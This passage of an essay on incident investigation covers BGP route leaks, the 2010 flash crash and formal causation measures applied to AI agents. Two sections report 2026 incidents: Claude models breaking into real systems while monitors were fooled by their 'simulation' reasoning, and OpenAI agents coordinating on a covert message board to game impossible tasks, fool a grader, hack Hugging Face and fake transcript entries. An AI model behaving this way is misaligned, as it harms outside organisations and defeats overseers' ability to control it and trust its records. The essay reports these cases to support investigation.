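Collectors are less reliable for measuring the size of a leak. A network normally sends a collector only the routes it has chosen, not the alternatives it rejected, and a network without a direct connection to the collector is visible only through its neighbours. Qrator's collector wasn't connected to Verizon and picked up about 6,700 leaked blocks. Toonk counted roughly 20,000. Catchpoint's *A Provider-to-Provider Route Leak Incident Review* (2020) used RouteViews, which was connected to Verizon, and found more than 65,000 blocks belonging to over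 4,000 networks. (Catchpoint also dates the leak two days late.) All three agreed on who had leaked the routes, though their estimates of the size differed by up to about tenfold.

The recorded path can also be wrong. Cloudflare never announced the split routes, but the archive showed it as their origin because the optimiser had kept Cloudflare's number at the end of the path. In another type of leak that Sriram and colleagues describe, a network removes the existing path and announces the block as its own. An investigator who trusted the recorded path would accuse the wrong network or miss the responsible one.

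Automatic detectors that search these records for leaks raise many alarms that don't matter. After a link fails or recovers, networks adjust at different speeds, so odd paths can appear briefly. Madory argues in *Ephemeral Leaks and Automated BGP Route Leak Detection* that many reported leaks are brief side effects of this process and rarely disrupt traffic.

One such report attracted attention in January 2026, when a newsletter noticed a leak at the Venezuelan provider CANTV around the time the US captured President Maduro, and some people suspected a cyberattack. In *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela*, Herdes found eleven leak events involving CANTV since the beginning of December. That suggests poor routing policies at CANTV rather than an operation timed for the raid, but Herdes concluded that it was impossible to be certain. The records showed that routes had leaked and how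 often, but an investigator needs other evidence to determine why.

### Locating the origin of a routing change

A network that leaks routes usually stays on their paths, so its number is in the record. Many other routing changes are harder to trace. For example, if a link fails, thousands of routes may move to new paths that don't include it.

A single failure or policy change produces many messages, so researchers first work out which messages belong together. Chang, Govindan and Heidemann, in *The Temporal and Topological Characteristics of BGP Path Changes*, grouped messages that arrived close together in time and had related paths. Researchers then compare the paths each collector saw before and after the event. The fault may lie somewhere on the old path if a route disappeared, while the change may lie on the new path if a more attractive route appeared.

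The next step is to compare what different networks observed. Suppose three distant networks all lose their usual path to the same destination, and the three old paths share only one link. The investigator would suspect that link first, but can probably rule it out if routes to many other destinations still use it normally.

Feldmann and colleagues (2004), in *Locating Internet Routing Instabilities*, applied this reasoning to many blocks of addresses and hundreds of observation points at once. They first tested the method in simulations by breaking links, and it found most of the links they broke. Real networks delay and combine messages in ways the simulation didn't, so they added rules of thumb before applying the method to real data. In most cases they could narrow the origin down to a single network or the connection between two. Lambert, Meulle and Lutton (2005), in *Revisiting Interdomain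 Root Cause Analysis from multiple vantage points*, worked on the same problem for network operators, who want to know which neighbour to call during an outage and which peers are unreliable in the long run.

However, the network responsible is sometimes on neither the old path nor the new one. Suppose a collector gets its data from network S, which reaches destination D through network A. One of A's customers, C, starts offering A a roundabout route to D. A switches to it, since networks usually prefer routes through paying customers. The route through A is now longer than one through E and F, so S switches to that one. The collector shows the path changing from S–A–D to S–E–F–D, and C doesn't appear in either.

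*PoiRoot* (Javed et al., 2013) describes a system for such cases. It starts from a model of how networks choose routes, which the researchers used to prove which networks could be responsible for a given change. The system then works backwards. S left A because A's route had become longer, so the system must find out why A's route changed. To do that, it needs A's current path, which S no longer passes on to anyone. PoiRoot obtains such hidden paths by combining measurement tools, including ones that send test traffic through the network. A's path leads to C, so the system investigates C in the same way, and continues until it reaches a network whose change isn't explained by a change in any other network.

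In controlled experiments, where the researchers made the routing changes themselves and so knew the cause, PoiRoot identified it every time, compared with 61.7% for earlier methods. It usually narrowed the cause down to one network or two neighbouring networks. Its accuracy on ordinary internet traffic is harder to judge because the true cause is rarely known. Its routing model is one possible source of error, since networks often choose routes for reasons that standard models leave out, such as private agreements. PoiRoot also uses "root cause" to mean the network responsible. AWS could name a particular race condition, but an outsider who has correctly identified a network still doesn't know what went wrong inside it.

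### A leak with an inside account

Cloudflare caused a route leak on 22 January 2026. Herdes and Strickx (2026) report in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that engineers wanted a router in Miami to stop announcing certain addresses that belonged to a data centre in Bogotá. In effect, the router's rules made it announce any route that was both internal and on a list of Bogotá addresses. Cloudflare's automation deleted the list condition but left the rest of each rule, so the router announced every internal route. On this type of router, "internal" includes routes that Cloudflare has learned from peers elsewhere and shared across its backbone.

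The router therefore began to announce peers' routes to Cloudflare's providers and to other peers. Traffic that should not have come through Miami congested the link to Atlanta. The router also discarded up to about 12 gigabits of traffic per second because its firewall accepted only traffic for Cloudflare and its customers. The leak began at 20:25 UTC. The network team started investigating at 20:40, and an engineer reversed the change by hand at 20:50.

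Herdes and Strickx also print records from public collectors. The earliest is from 20:26:23, which fits Cloudflare's timeline. In one record, the path runs from Meta to Cloudflare to Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers. Anyone who knew that Meta was Cloudflare's peer could have recognised this as a leak by Cloudflare, but no collector could have shown the deleted list. For the 2019 leak, by contrast, there is plenty of outside evidence but no inside account from DQE, Allegheny or Verizon, so people still argue about their filters.

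### Proving who could announce a route

Routing registries help investigators, but some of their entries are out of date or too broad. APNIC's *Latest BGP hijack targets hosting software vendor* notes that many of the lists that networks use to build filters have grown so large that the filters let through most routes. Signed records are better evidence. Under the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), the holder of a block of IP addresses can sign a record of which network may originate routes to it and how small a part of the block that network may announce.

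Cloudflare had signed such a statement for 104.26.0.0/20 that didn't allow routes for smaller blocks. The leaked route was for a smaller block, 104.26.0.0/21, so any router that checked the statement could have rejected it. AT&T was already dropping such routes from its peers. The statement dates from August 2018, ten months before the leak, so nobody could suspect Cloudflare of writing it after the fact.

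This check covers only the origin and size of the block. BTW Media's *Cloudflare the June 2019 route leak and accountability beyond the network edge* points out that an ordinary /20 leaked through Allegheny could have passed as valid, because Cloudflare was entitled to originate it. Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues (2017) likewise concluded in an internet standards draft, *Methods for Detection and Mitigation of BGP Route Leaks*, that checking origins offers only limited protection against leaks.

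Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) helps networks check a route's path by having each network sign a list of its providers. Cloudflare explains that a normal path goes up from customers to providers, may cross once between large networks, and then goes down to the destination. When Verizon receives a route from a customer, every earlier step should have gone up. If DQE had signed a list of its providers in 2019, Allegheny wouldn't have been on it, so Verizon could have recognised that the step from DQE to Allegheny went down and rejected the route. But ASPA was still a draft then. Even now, the check may be inconclusive if networks on the path haven't signed their lists, and Herdes and Strickx describe adoption as a long-term goal.

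RFC 9234, a standard from 2022, lets networks detect leaks without signatures. Two neighbouring networks tell each other whether they are customer, provider or peer, and they mark any route sent to a customer or peer to show that it should then go only to customers. If a customer sends a marked route back to a provider, the provider can recognise the leak. Madory argues in *Beyond Their Intended Scope* that this mark could have helped in an April 2025 leak by a company that protects networks from attacks. In January 2026, Cloudflare was still testing how equipment makers had implemented the standard.

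Signed data can therefore prove that an announcement went beyond what the address holder authorised, and in some cases that a path was improper, but it can't prove intent or show which employee or program made the mistake.

### Borrowing from collectors to investigate agents

Levy could search millions of lines with a few commands because every network writes its paths in the same format. Each network also has a number that is the same in every collector's records, and Levy could look up Allegheny's number to see what its owner had registered. The organisations that run the main public collectors had no stake in whether Verizon or Noction took the blame. Investigators of AI agents would also benefit from a common format, stable identifiers and neutral record keepers. Stable identifiers would be harder to design for agents, though, because a company can start a hundred copies of an agent in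 a minute or replace the model behind it without changing the agent's name. Investigators would need to be able to use an agent's identifier to find the responsible company and the version that was running.

In the hypothetical tomato order, a neutral copy of the messages would show the order for 100,000 trays and the supplier's acceptance. It wouldn't show the missing check, just as no collector recorded Verizon's missing filter. But if the supplier had registered its rule for unusually large orders beforehand, an outsider could compare the order with the rule and conclude that the supplier's agent should have held the order for a person to review.

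No public record like RouteViews or RIPE RIS exists for messages between companies' agents, and one would be hard to create. Network operators announce routes so that others will know about them, whereas orders reveal prices and business plans. Companies may be willing to share such messages only with an investigator, under agreed rules. Even without publishing anything, they could copy BGP's practice of attaching the path to each route. If the confirmed order had included the retailer's original request for 100,000 tins, the freight company could have seen that something was wrong before it booked twenty lorries.

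## Reports on incidents among automated agents

Financial exchanges keep something like the shared record that AI agents lack. The programs that trade on them belong to rival firms and react to one another within fractions of a second, but every order passes through the exchange, which logs it with the account that sent it. Most of these programs follow fixed rules and contain no language model. When trading programs took part in a sudden crash in 2010, investigators had better evidence than anyone would have about the order for tomatoes, but they still arrived at several explanations.

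### The crash of 6 May 2010

That afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points and then regained much of the loss. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), $1 trillion in market value briefly disappeared. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated jointly with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The two agencies released preliminary findings within two weeks and final ones on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

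The regulators concentrated on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. They looked particularly at the firms with the largest positions among the roughly 250 that had traded it between 2 and 3 pm. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported that one firm stood out because it had only sold, from 2:32 to 2:51 pm.

The final report starts with a nervous market in which many buyers were holding back. At 2:32 an investment company set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites the report's finding that these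 firms built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The price fell by about 3% in those four minutes. The firms were also trading heavily with one another, which raised the volume and so made the selling program sell faster.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, and afterwards the price began to recover. Many individual shares also ran short of buyers.

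The regulators concluded that one large automated sale in a thin market had set off the crash. They had a reasonable comparison, because the same investor had sold a similar quantity earlier that year, partly by hand, over more than five hours, without a crash. But the market was calmer then, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the program. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* mentions that the investor could instead have used a single block sale, a broker, or a trader managing the sale personally on 6 May.

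The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-Mini market, objected that the sale was only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while it was under way. The first figure is a poor measure of the sale's effect during a few minutes when buyers were scarce, and the second mostly follows from the program's own rule. The exchange also defended the orders as a legitimate hedge, which is relevant to blame but not to whether they moved the price. A stronger point is that the program sold more than half of its contracts after the price had started to rise. The sale could have caused the crash only in combination with the market conditions at the time.

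Andrei Kirilenko, then the CFTC's chief economist, and colleagues studied what the high-frequency traders had done, using the exchange's audit trail, which lists each trade with the accounts on both sides. Slides for their study, *The Flash Crash*, show that 15,422 traders made more than a million E-Mini trades on 6 May, about twice the daily volume of the previous three days. The researchers sorted the traders by behaviour and classed 16 as high-frequency. They concluded that these 16 had not triggered the crash and had traded much as they did on ordinary days, but that their usual response to heavy selling had made the price swings worse.

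The firms could have done harm even while trading as usual, because trading that is harmless in a busy market may be harmful when few people are buying. The study also has a short baseline of three earlier days, and it covers only one contract, so it doesn't show how the same firms traded shares.

In 2015 American authorities added another explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader. On the day of the crash, Sarao had run a program that placed large sell orders and kept moving them away from the market price so that nobody would accept them. This practice, called spoofing, makes it look as though many people want to sell. The orders totaled up to about $200 million, and the CFTC argued that they had contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Kirilenko's team used records of completed trades, which don't include such orders.

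Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea established that he had deceived other traders, but it could not show how much he had contributed to the crash. He had switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall, and he had used it on many other days without a similar crash.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the investigators asked different questions. The regulators asked what had set off the fall at that moment, Kirilenko's team asked whether the fastest traders had behaved unusually, and the prosecutors asked whether one man had broken the law. The sale could have triggered the fall, while the high-frequency traders amplified it and the spoofing contributed to it. The remaining disagreement is over how far the price would have fallen without the sale, or without Sarao. Investigators couldn't determine that from the audit trail, because it recorded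 only the market that had both.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

AI companies have begun to publish investigations too. In September 2026 Anthropic released *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing hacking exercises, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the mistake was in an outside company's test environment.

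Anthropic found the incidents only by searching for them. A first review of 141,006 test runs turned up three. Staff discovered the fourth in August while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. The first review had missed this incident because it did not cover a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff then scanned about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

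The transcripts include each action and the reasoning the model wrote before it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that the systems they were attacking were simulated. By September, the company had acknowledged that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements.

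A set of tests changed the assessment. For the most serious incident, which involved a model called Claude Mythos 5, the investigators showed each tool result the model had received, by itself, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said the system was real for about 1% of its actions. The investigators also altered the transcript at chosen points and let the model continue. Stronger hints that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It dropped its original plan only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated version to attack instead.

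Claude Opus 4.7 had made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission, partly because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. In the unaltered reruns, it acted against the target about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was long established barely changed this rate, while a notice forbidding access reduced it to about 23% and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

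These tests let the investigators treat the set-up and the models' conduct as separate failures. The misconfiguration let the models reach outside systems, and poor judgement led them to attack those systems. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been properly isolated, or if the models had stopped at the first clear signs of a real target. Either fix would have been enough, as with Allegheny and Verizon, and Anthropic is making both.

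Ezell and colleagues propose looking for causes of agent incidents in three places: the agent's surroundings, the way its developers built and trained it, and errors in its own observation or reasoning. Anthropic's investigators found no single root cause, and had the most trouble determining the role of training. Anthropic had left some exercises out of Mythos 5's final training that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done, partly because staff worried that the exercises made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake that probably contributed. But mild forms of the same biased reasoning also appeared in the training of other models, and they did not become more common as training went on.

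They could not establish what Mythos 5 "believed" either. Tools that examine a model's internal activity gave weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it hadn't written down, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what such evidence meant.

Chance also made the incidents difficult to interpret. In one, an unreleased research model recognised a real company's name and stopped attacking the company, which looks like good judgement in the transcript. When the investigators restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. The record of a single run can therefore make an agent look more or less careful than it is.

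Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it afterwards. One of Anthropic's automatic monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it concluded from the model's talk of a simulation that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. An investigator who asks an AI to read the transcripts should probably have it read them both with and without the reasoning.

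Each run involved a single copy of Claude, so the assessment shows how to examine one agent and its surroundings, but not how agents affect one another.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

The best-investigated incident of that kind began at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but the agents shared a store of software packages and discovered they could leave messages in it. They found a way onto the internet, shared passwords and techniques, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

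OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Their main method was to trace each message to the agents that wrote and read it. To check for gaps in their collection of transcripts, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in the collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and compared their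 estimates with 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved.

The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. At first, they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their third visit, they received nearly 1,200, chosen because the agents in them had interacted with the board. With these, they could confirm for the first time that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout. They also found that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was part of an agent's name.

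Following the messages let them explain behaviour that would make little sense in one transcript. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. An agent stuck on one of these posted a request for help, and others soon replied. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they held these answers back because they believed an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, which OpenAI had not set up, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

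Some agents had a large influence on the rest. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Participation in the attack also rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one agent reproduced another's way into Hugging Face's systems and posted it.

If the agent that started the board had not done so, another probably would have before long. Other agents had set up a smaller board five hours earlier, and OpenAI's technical report describes agents leaving each other notes in the same package store since May. The agent that started the board is therefore a poor choice of root cause, and it would be better to fix the shared store and the impossible tasks.

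The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a faked exchange with a tool, in which the command or the result wasn't real. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would be harder to notice. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that they had altered the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out.

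There was far too much material for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. It made errors that they sometimes didn't catch for a while, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. The investigators never learned why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July.

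No one outside OpenAI has published an investigation of the whole incident. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, and the agreement excluded the models' training, the safeguards and OpenAI's response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the full sequence, from the events before the attack to the days after it, appears only in OpenAI's account. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, but it needed OpenAI's agreement to publish non-public information. METR also admits that it made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

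OpenAI's account provides some of the most useful evidence about missed warnings. On 27 June, after an alert, its staff linked suspicious activity to a test in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents used the store so heavily that it went down. OpenAI paused some tests, closed the weaknesses it had found and restarted on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response hadn't yet grasped the importance of the messages, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

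When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent had been in its systems but not which model it was or who was running it, according to Elcomsoft. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

OpenAI owned all the agents, and about 95% of those in the attack ran on the same model. One company could therefore supply almost every transcript. If the agents had belonged to a retailer, a supplier and a freight company, METR would have had to ask all three for transcripts, and a refusal from any of them would have left some messages without a known author or reader.

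### Events that happen close together

The agents on the message board also tried root cause analysis. The containers they ran in, which were meant to keep them apart, sometimes reset without warning. One agent blamed a shortage of memory, until others reported resets when memory use was low. After a wave of resets, another agent decided that they followed a schedule and told the other agents to prepare for the next wave, which didn't arrive on time. Eventually, an agent built an automatic log that recorded exactly when each reset happened and was designed to distinguish between several possible mechanisms.

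METR's investigators also had to reason from timing. One agent had warned the others to stop a risky experiment because the volunteers had fallen silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute interval for hours before or after. That makes the experiment a plausible cause, but the investigators didn't have time to confirm it.

Timing is even weaker evidence when the failures happen in different companies. Suppose a bank's website and an airline's booking system go down in the same week. Perhaps both companies were hurrying to repair newly discovered security flaws and each made its own mistake. The shared pressure would then explain the timing without the attack or cascade that people might suspect.

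At least one case involved an indirect connection. Organisations were hurrying to repair security flaws that AI had discovered, and the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such a repair. Two organisations under the same pressure can each break something in the same week without either failure affecting the other. To show that a failure had spread, an investigator would need to find a link between them, such as a faulty update, a message or a shared supplier.

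## What it means for an agent to have caused an outcome

Verizon could have stopped the 2019 route leak by filtering Allegheny's routes, so it seems fair to call the missing filter a cause. The same reasoning works less well for the agent that started OpenAI's message board, since another agent would probably have started one soon. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued over such cases for decades, and their definitions of cause are used in software that attributes failures to agents. Applying different definitions to the same incident can lead to different conclusions, so an investigator needs to know what each one measures.

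### A model of the tomato order

A structural causal model describes an incident with variables and equations. Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* divides the variables into exogenous variables, which represent the background that the investigator takes for granted, and endogenous variables, which represent the events under investigation. An equation determines the value of each endogenous variable from the other variables.

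Three endogenous variables are enough to start with for the tomato order. M is 1 if the buying agent misreads the pack size and 0 if it doesn't. K is 1 if the supplier's agent skips its check. T is 1 if more tins arrive than the warehouse can hold. The background includes whatever made the agents act as they did, such as the random draws by which a language model picks its words. The check would have caught the misread order, so the overflow needs both faults:

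T = min(M, K)

As in a computer program, the equals sign means that the right side determines the left, not the reverse. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. To find out what would have happened if the buying agent had read the pack size correctly, the investigator sets M to 0, leaves K at 1, and gets T = 0. Looking at other days when the agent read it correctly would not answer this question, because those days may have differed in other ways.

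Halpern and Pearl mostly assume that the equations contain no loops, so that the background determines the value of every variable. Agents that reply to each other seem to violate this assumption. The investigator can satisfy it by giving each message its own variable, because the supplier's second reply depends only on earlier messages.

Finding the right equations is much harder than solving them. AWS's engineers could work out their equations from the DNS programs' code. Nobody can do that for a language model, and nobody had an equation for the price of the E-Mini during the crash of May 2010. The definitions below all assume the equations are known.

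### The but-for test

Under the simplest definition, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the event. The idea goes back at least to David Hume in 1748. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, which deals with claims for harm. Both faults in the tomato order meet this definition, since setting either M or K to 0 prevents the overflow.

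The but-for test fails when either of two faults is enough to cause the outcome. Suppose the warehouse has room for exactly the 100,000 tins the retailer wanted. A software bug at the supplier has duplicated the order, and in this version the supplier's check only looks for duplicates. If the buying agent misreads the pack size, at least a million tins arrive, whether or not the supplier's agent does its check. If the buying agent orders correctly but the supplier's agent skips the check, 200,000 arrive. Either number overflows the warehouse, so the equation becomes T = max(M, K). Now suppose both agents go wrong. Correcting either agent's fault alone would not have prevented the overflow, so under the test neither fault was a cause.

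The but-for test also gives the wrong answer when one cause forestalls another, which philosophers call preemption. Suppose the retailer keeps a standby buying agent, which places the order if it finds that the regular agent hasn't. The standby runs on the same model and would misread the pack size in the same way, and the supplier's agent would accept the order from either. The regular agent orders a million tins, and the standby sees the order and does nothing. If the regular agent hadn't placed the order, the standby would have placed the same one. The test therefore doesn't count the regular agent's order as a cause, even though the lorries were loaded to fill it.

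### Halpern and Pearl's repair

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for question but let the investigator ask it under changed circumstances. In the version with the duplicated order, the overflow would depend on the misreading if the supplier's agent had done its check. Deciding which changes to allow is difficult. If the investigator could change anything, the standby would also count as a cause, because the overflow would have depended on it if the regular agent had not placed an order.

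The definition has three versions, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. In this section, "cause" means the 2005 version unless the text says otherwise. An event is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. Both the event and the outcome happened.
2. The investigator can divide the endogenous variables into a path, which includes the event, and the rest, and can find alternative values for the event and the rest such that:
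   (a) with all these alternative values in place, the outcome does not happen; and
   (b) with the event as it really was, the outcome still happens if any or all of the rest take their alternative values, even if any of the variables on the path are also put back to their actual values.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing could count as the cause of a fire.

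In the case of the duplicated order, the misreading meets all three conditions. The investigator sets K to 0, as if the supplier's agent had done its check. The overflow then happens if the buying agent misreads the pack size, and not otherwise. The skipped check is also a cause, which the investigator can show in the same way by setting M to 0, as if the buying agent had read the pack size correctly.

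The standby needs a more detailed model. Let A be 1 if the regular agent places the wrong order, R be 1 if the standby is ready to place it, and B be 1 if the standby actually does so. Then:

B = (1 − A) × R

T = max(A, B)

On the day, the regular agent placed its order (A = 1), and the standby was ready (R = 1) but didn't order (B = 0). If the investigator holds B at 0 and removes the regular agent's order, the warehouse doesn't overflow, so that order is a cause. The standby's readiness can make a difference only if the investigator sets A to 0. Condition 2(b) then requires the warehouse to overflow even when the investigator returns B to its actual value of 0. The warehouse doesn't overflow in that case, so the standby's readiness is not a cause.

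This works only because the model includes B. An investigator who left it out would have the equation T = max(A, R), in which the two agents are interchangeable. Halpern compares such variables to evidence in a murder trial about which side a bullet entered from. For the tomato order, the equivalent would be an entry in the standby's trace showing that it found an existing order and stopped.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) explains why the definition changed. In one example, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner with a different gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading of the unused gun was a cause of death. The 2005 version excluded it by tightening condition 2(b). The 2015 version is simpler and lets the investigator hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. Under this rule, the two faults in the duplicated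 order are together the cause, and each is only part of it. This distinguishes the duplicated order from the case in which both faults are needed. Under the 2005 version, each fault is a cause in both cases.

Causation is less clear when harm depends on quantities. In another of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, all three versions make both companies causes. If it takes 80, the larger polluter is a cause, but under the earlier versions the smaller one is a cause only if the larger could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is. Agents that use up a shared allowance for an online tool raise the same problem.

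Lawyers have a rival definition, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. The test handles the duplicated order, since each fault was sufficient by itself, but it has more trouble with preemption. If Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works, the poison and the drinking still look sufficient for her death. Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient" precisely enough to exclude the poison. A more formal version of the test comes close to the other definition, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which the two agree.

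All three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition count an event as a cause if it passes the but-for test. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that one definition is right, and he judges them by how useful they are. That seems a reasonable standard for investigators, provided they say which version they used.

### Degrees of responsibility

Whether an event is a cause is a yes-or-no question. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k + 1) if the event is a cause and 0 if it isn't. Here k is the smallest number of other variables that the investigator would have to change to make the outcome depend on the event.

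The main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other people would have to switch before any single vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6–5, any one of the six winning votes could change the result, so each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

In the original tomato order, correcting either fault would have prevented the overflow, so each has a degree of 1. With the duplicated order, correcting one fault makes a difference only if the other is also corrected, so each has a degree of 1/2. Because the degrees add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, they aren't shares of a whole, and an insurer couldn't use them to divide a bill.

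Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to check how well a system tolerates faults, since a component with a degree of 1 is critical. After a failure, a low degree makes repair harder, because it means that at least one other fault would have produced the same result.

In the standby example, the regular agent's degree depends on which circumstances the investigator considers reasonable. If the investigator may suppose that the standby was ready, found no order and still did nothing, the regular agent's degree is 1. If that seems too far-fetched, the investigator has to suppose that the standby was switched off, which counts as one change and lowers the degree to 1/2. The standby's degree is 0 either way.

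Halpern admits that the definition is naive. Suppose one voter controls 1,000 votes, another controls a single vote, and both vote for the winner. The small voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2 if the large voter can split the 1,000 votes between candidates, and 0 otherwise. Halpern mentions several alternatives, including giving variables different weights, but someone would then have to choose the weights.

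### Dividing the failure into shares

The Shapley value does produce shares. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. To apply it to an incident, the investigator treats the faults as players and defines v(S) as the result when the faults in a set S are present and all others are corrected. Here v(S) is 1 if the warehouse overflows and 0 if it doesn't. The investigator then adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much v rises with each addition. A fault's Shapley value is the average rise in v when that fault is added, taken over all the orders.

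Two faults can be added in only two orders. When both faults are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. When either is enough, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each fault averages 1/2 in both cases, so the investigator can't tell from the shares which case it is.

The standby agent also gets a share of 1/2, because its readiness to order would have been enough to cause the overflow if the regular agent's mistake had been corrected. The calculation doesn't account for the standby never having placed an order. That may suit someone who wants to know where the danger lay, but it would be an odd basis for charging the standby's developer half the cost.

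### Finding what to repair

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ask which changes would have prevented the failure. The investigator first declares which events may be changed. A minimal repair set is a set of these events such that correcting all of them makes the run succeed, but correcting only some of them does not. The answer consists of all such sets up to a chosen size. Li and colleagues acknowledge that looking for minimal sets is an old idea, and they cite a 1987 theory of diagnosis.

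When both faults are needed, correcting either one prevents the overflow, so there are two repair sets with one fault each. When either fault is enough, the only repair set is the pair. Faults with equal Shapley shares can therefore need different repairs. With the original order, the retailer could prevent the overflow by fixing only its buying agent. With the duplicated order, that fix would not prevent the overflow unless the supplier's agent also did its check.

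| | Both faults needed | Either fault enough | Regular agent and standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | Both pass | Neither passes | Neither passes |
| Cause (2005 version) | Each fault | Each fault | The regular agent's order |
| Cause (2015 version) | Each fault | The two faults together | The regular agent's order |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each | Regular agent 1 or 1/2, standby 0 |
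| Shapley share | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Minimal repair sets | {misreading}, {skipped check} | {misreading, skipped check} | {regular agent's order, standby's readiness} |

A repair may have to cover more than the agent that caused the failure. In the standby example, the regular agent's order caused the overflow, but the retailer has to correct both agents to prevent another one.

Researchers use "and" in opposite ways to describe failures involving two faults. Li and colleagues use "Joint-AND" when both faults must be repaired because either one is enough to cause the failure. Other researchers use "AND-failure" for a failure that occurs only when both faults are present.

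### When a mistake may not recur

So far, a fault has either happened or been corrected. If an investigator restarts an agent just before its mistake, however, the model draws again and may or may not repeat it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, allows for this by defining v(S) as the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S stay as they were and the agents redo the others. (The paper also describes software that estimates these probabilities.)

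Suppose the overflow needs both faults, and each recurs with probability 0.3 when the agent redoes that step, regardless of what the other agent does. Then:

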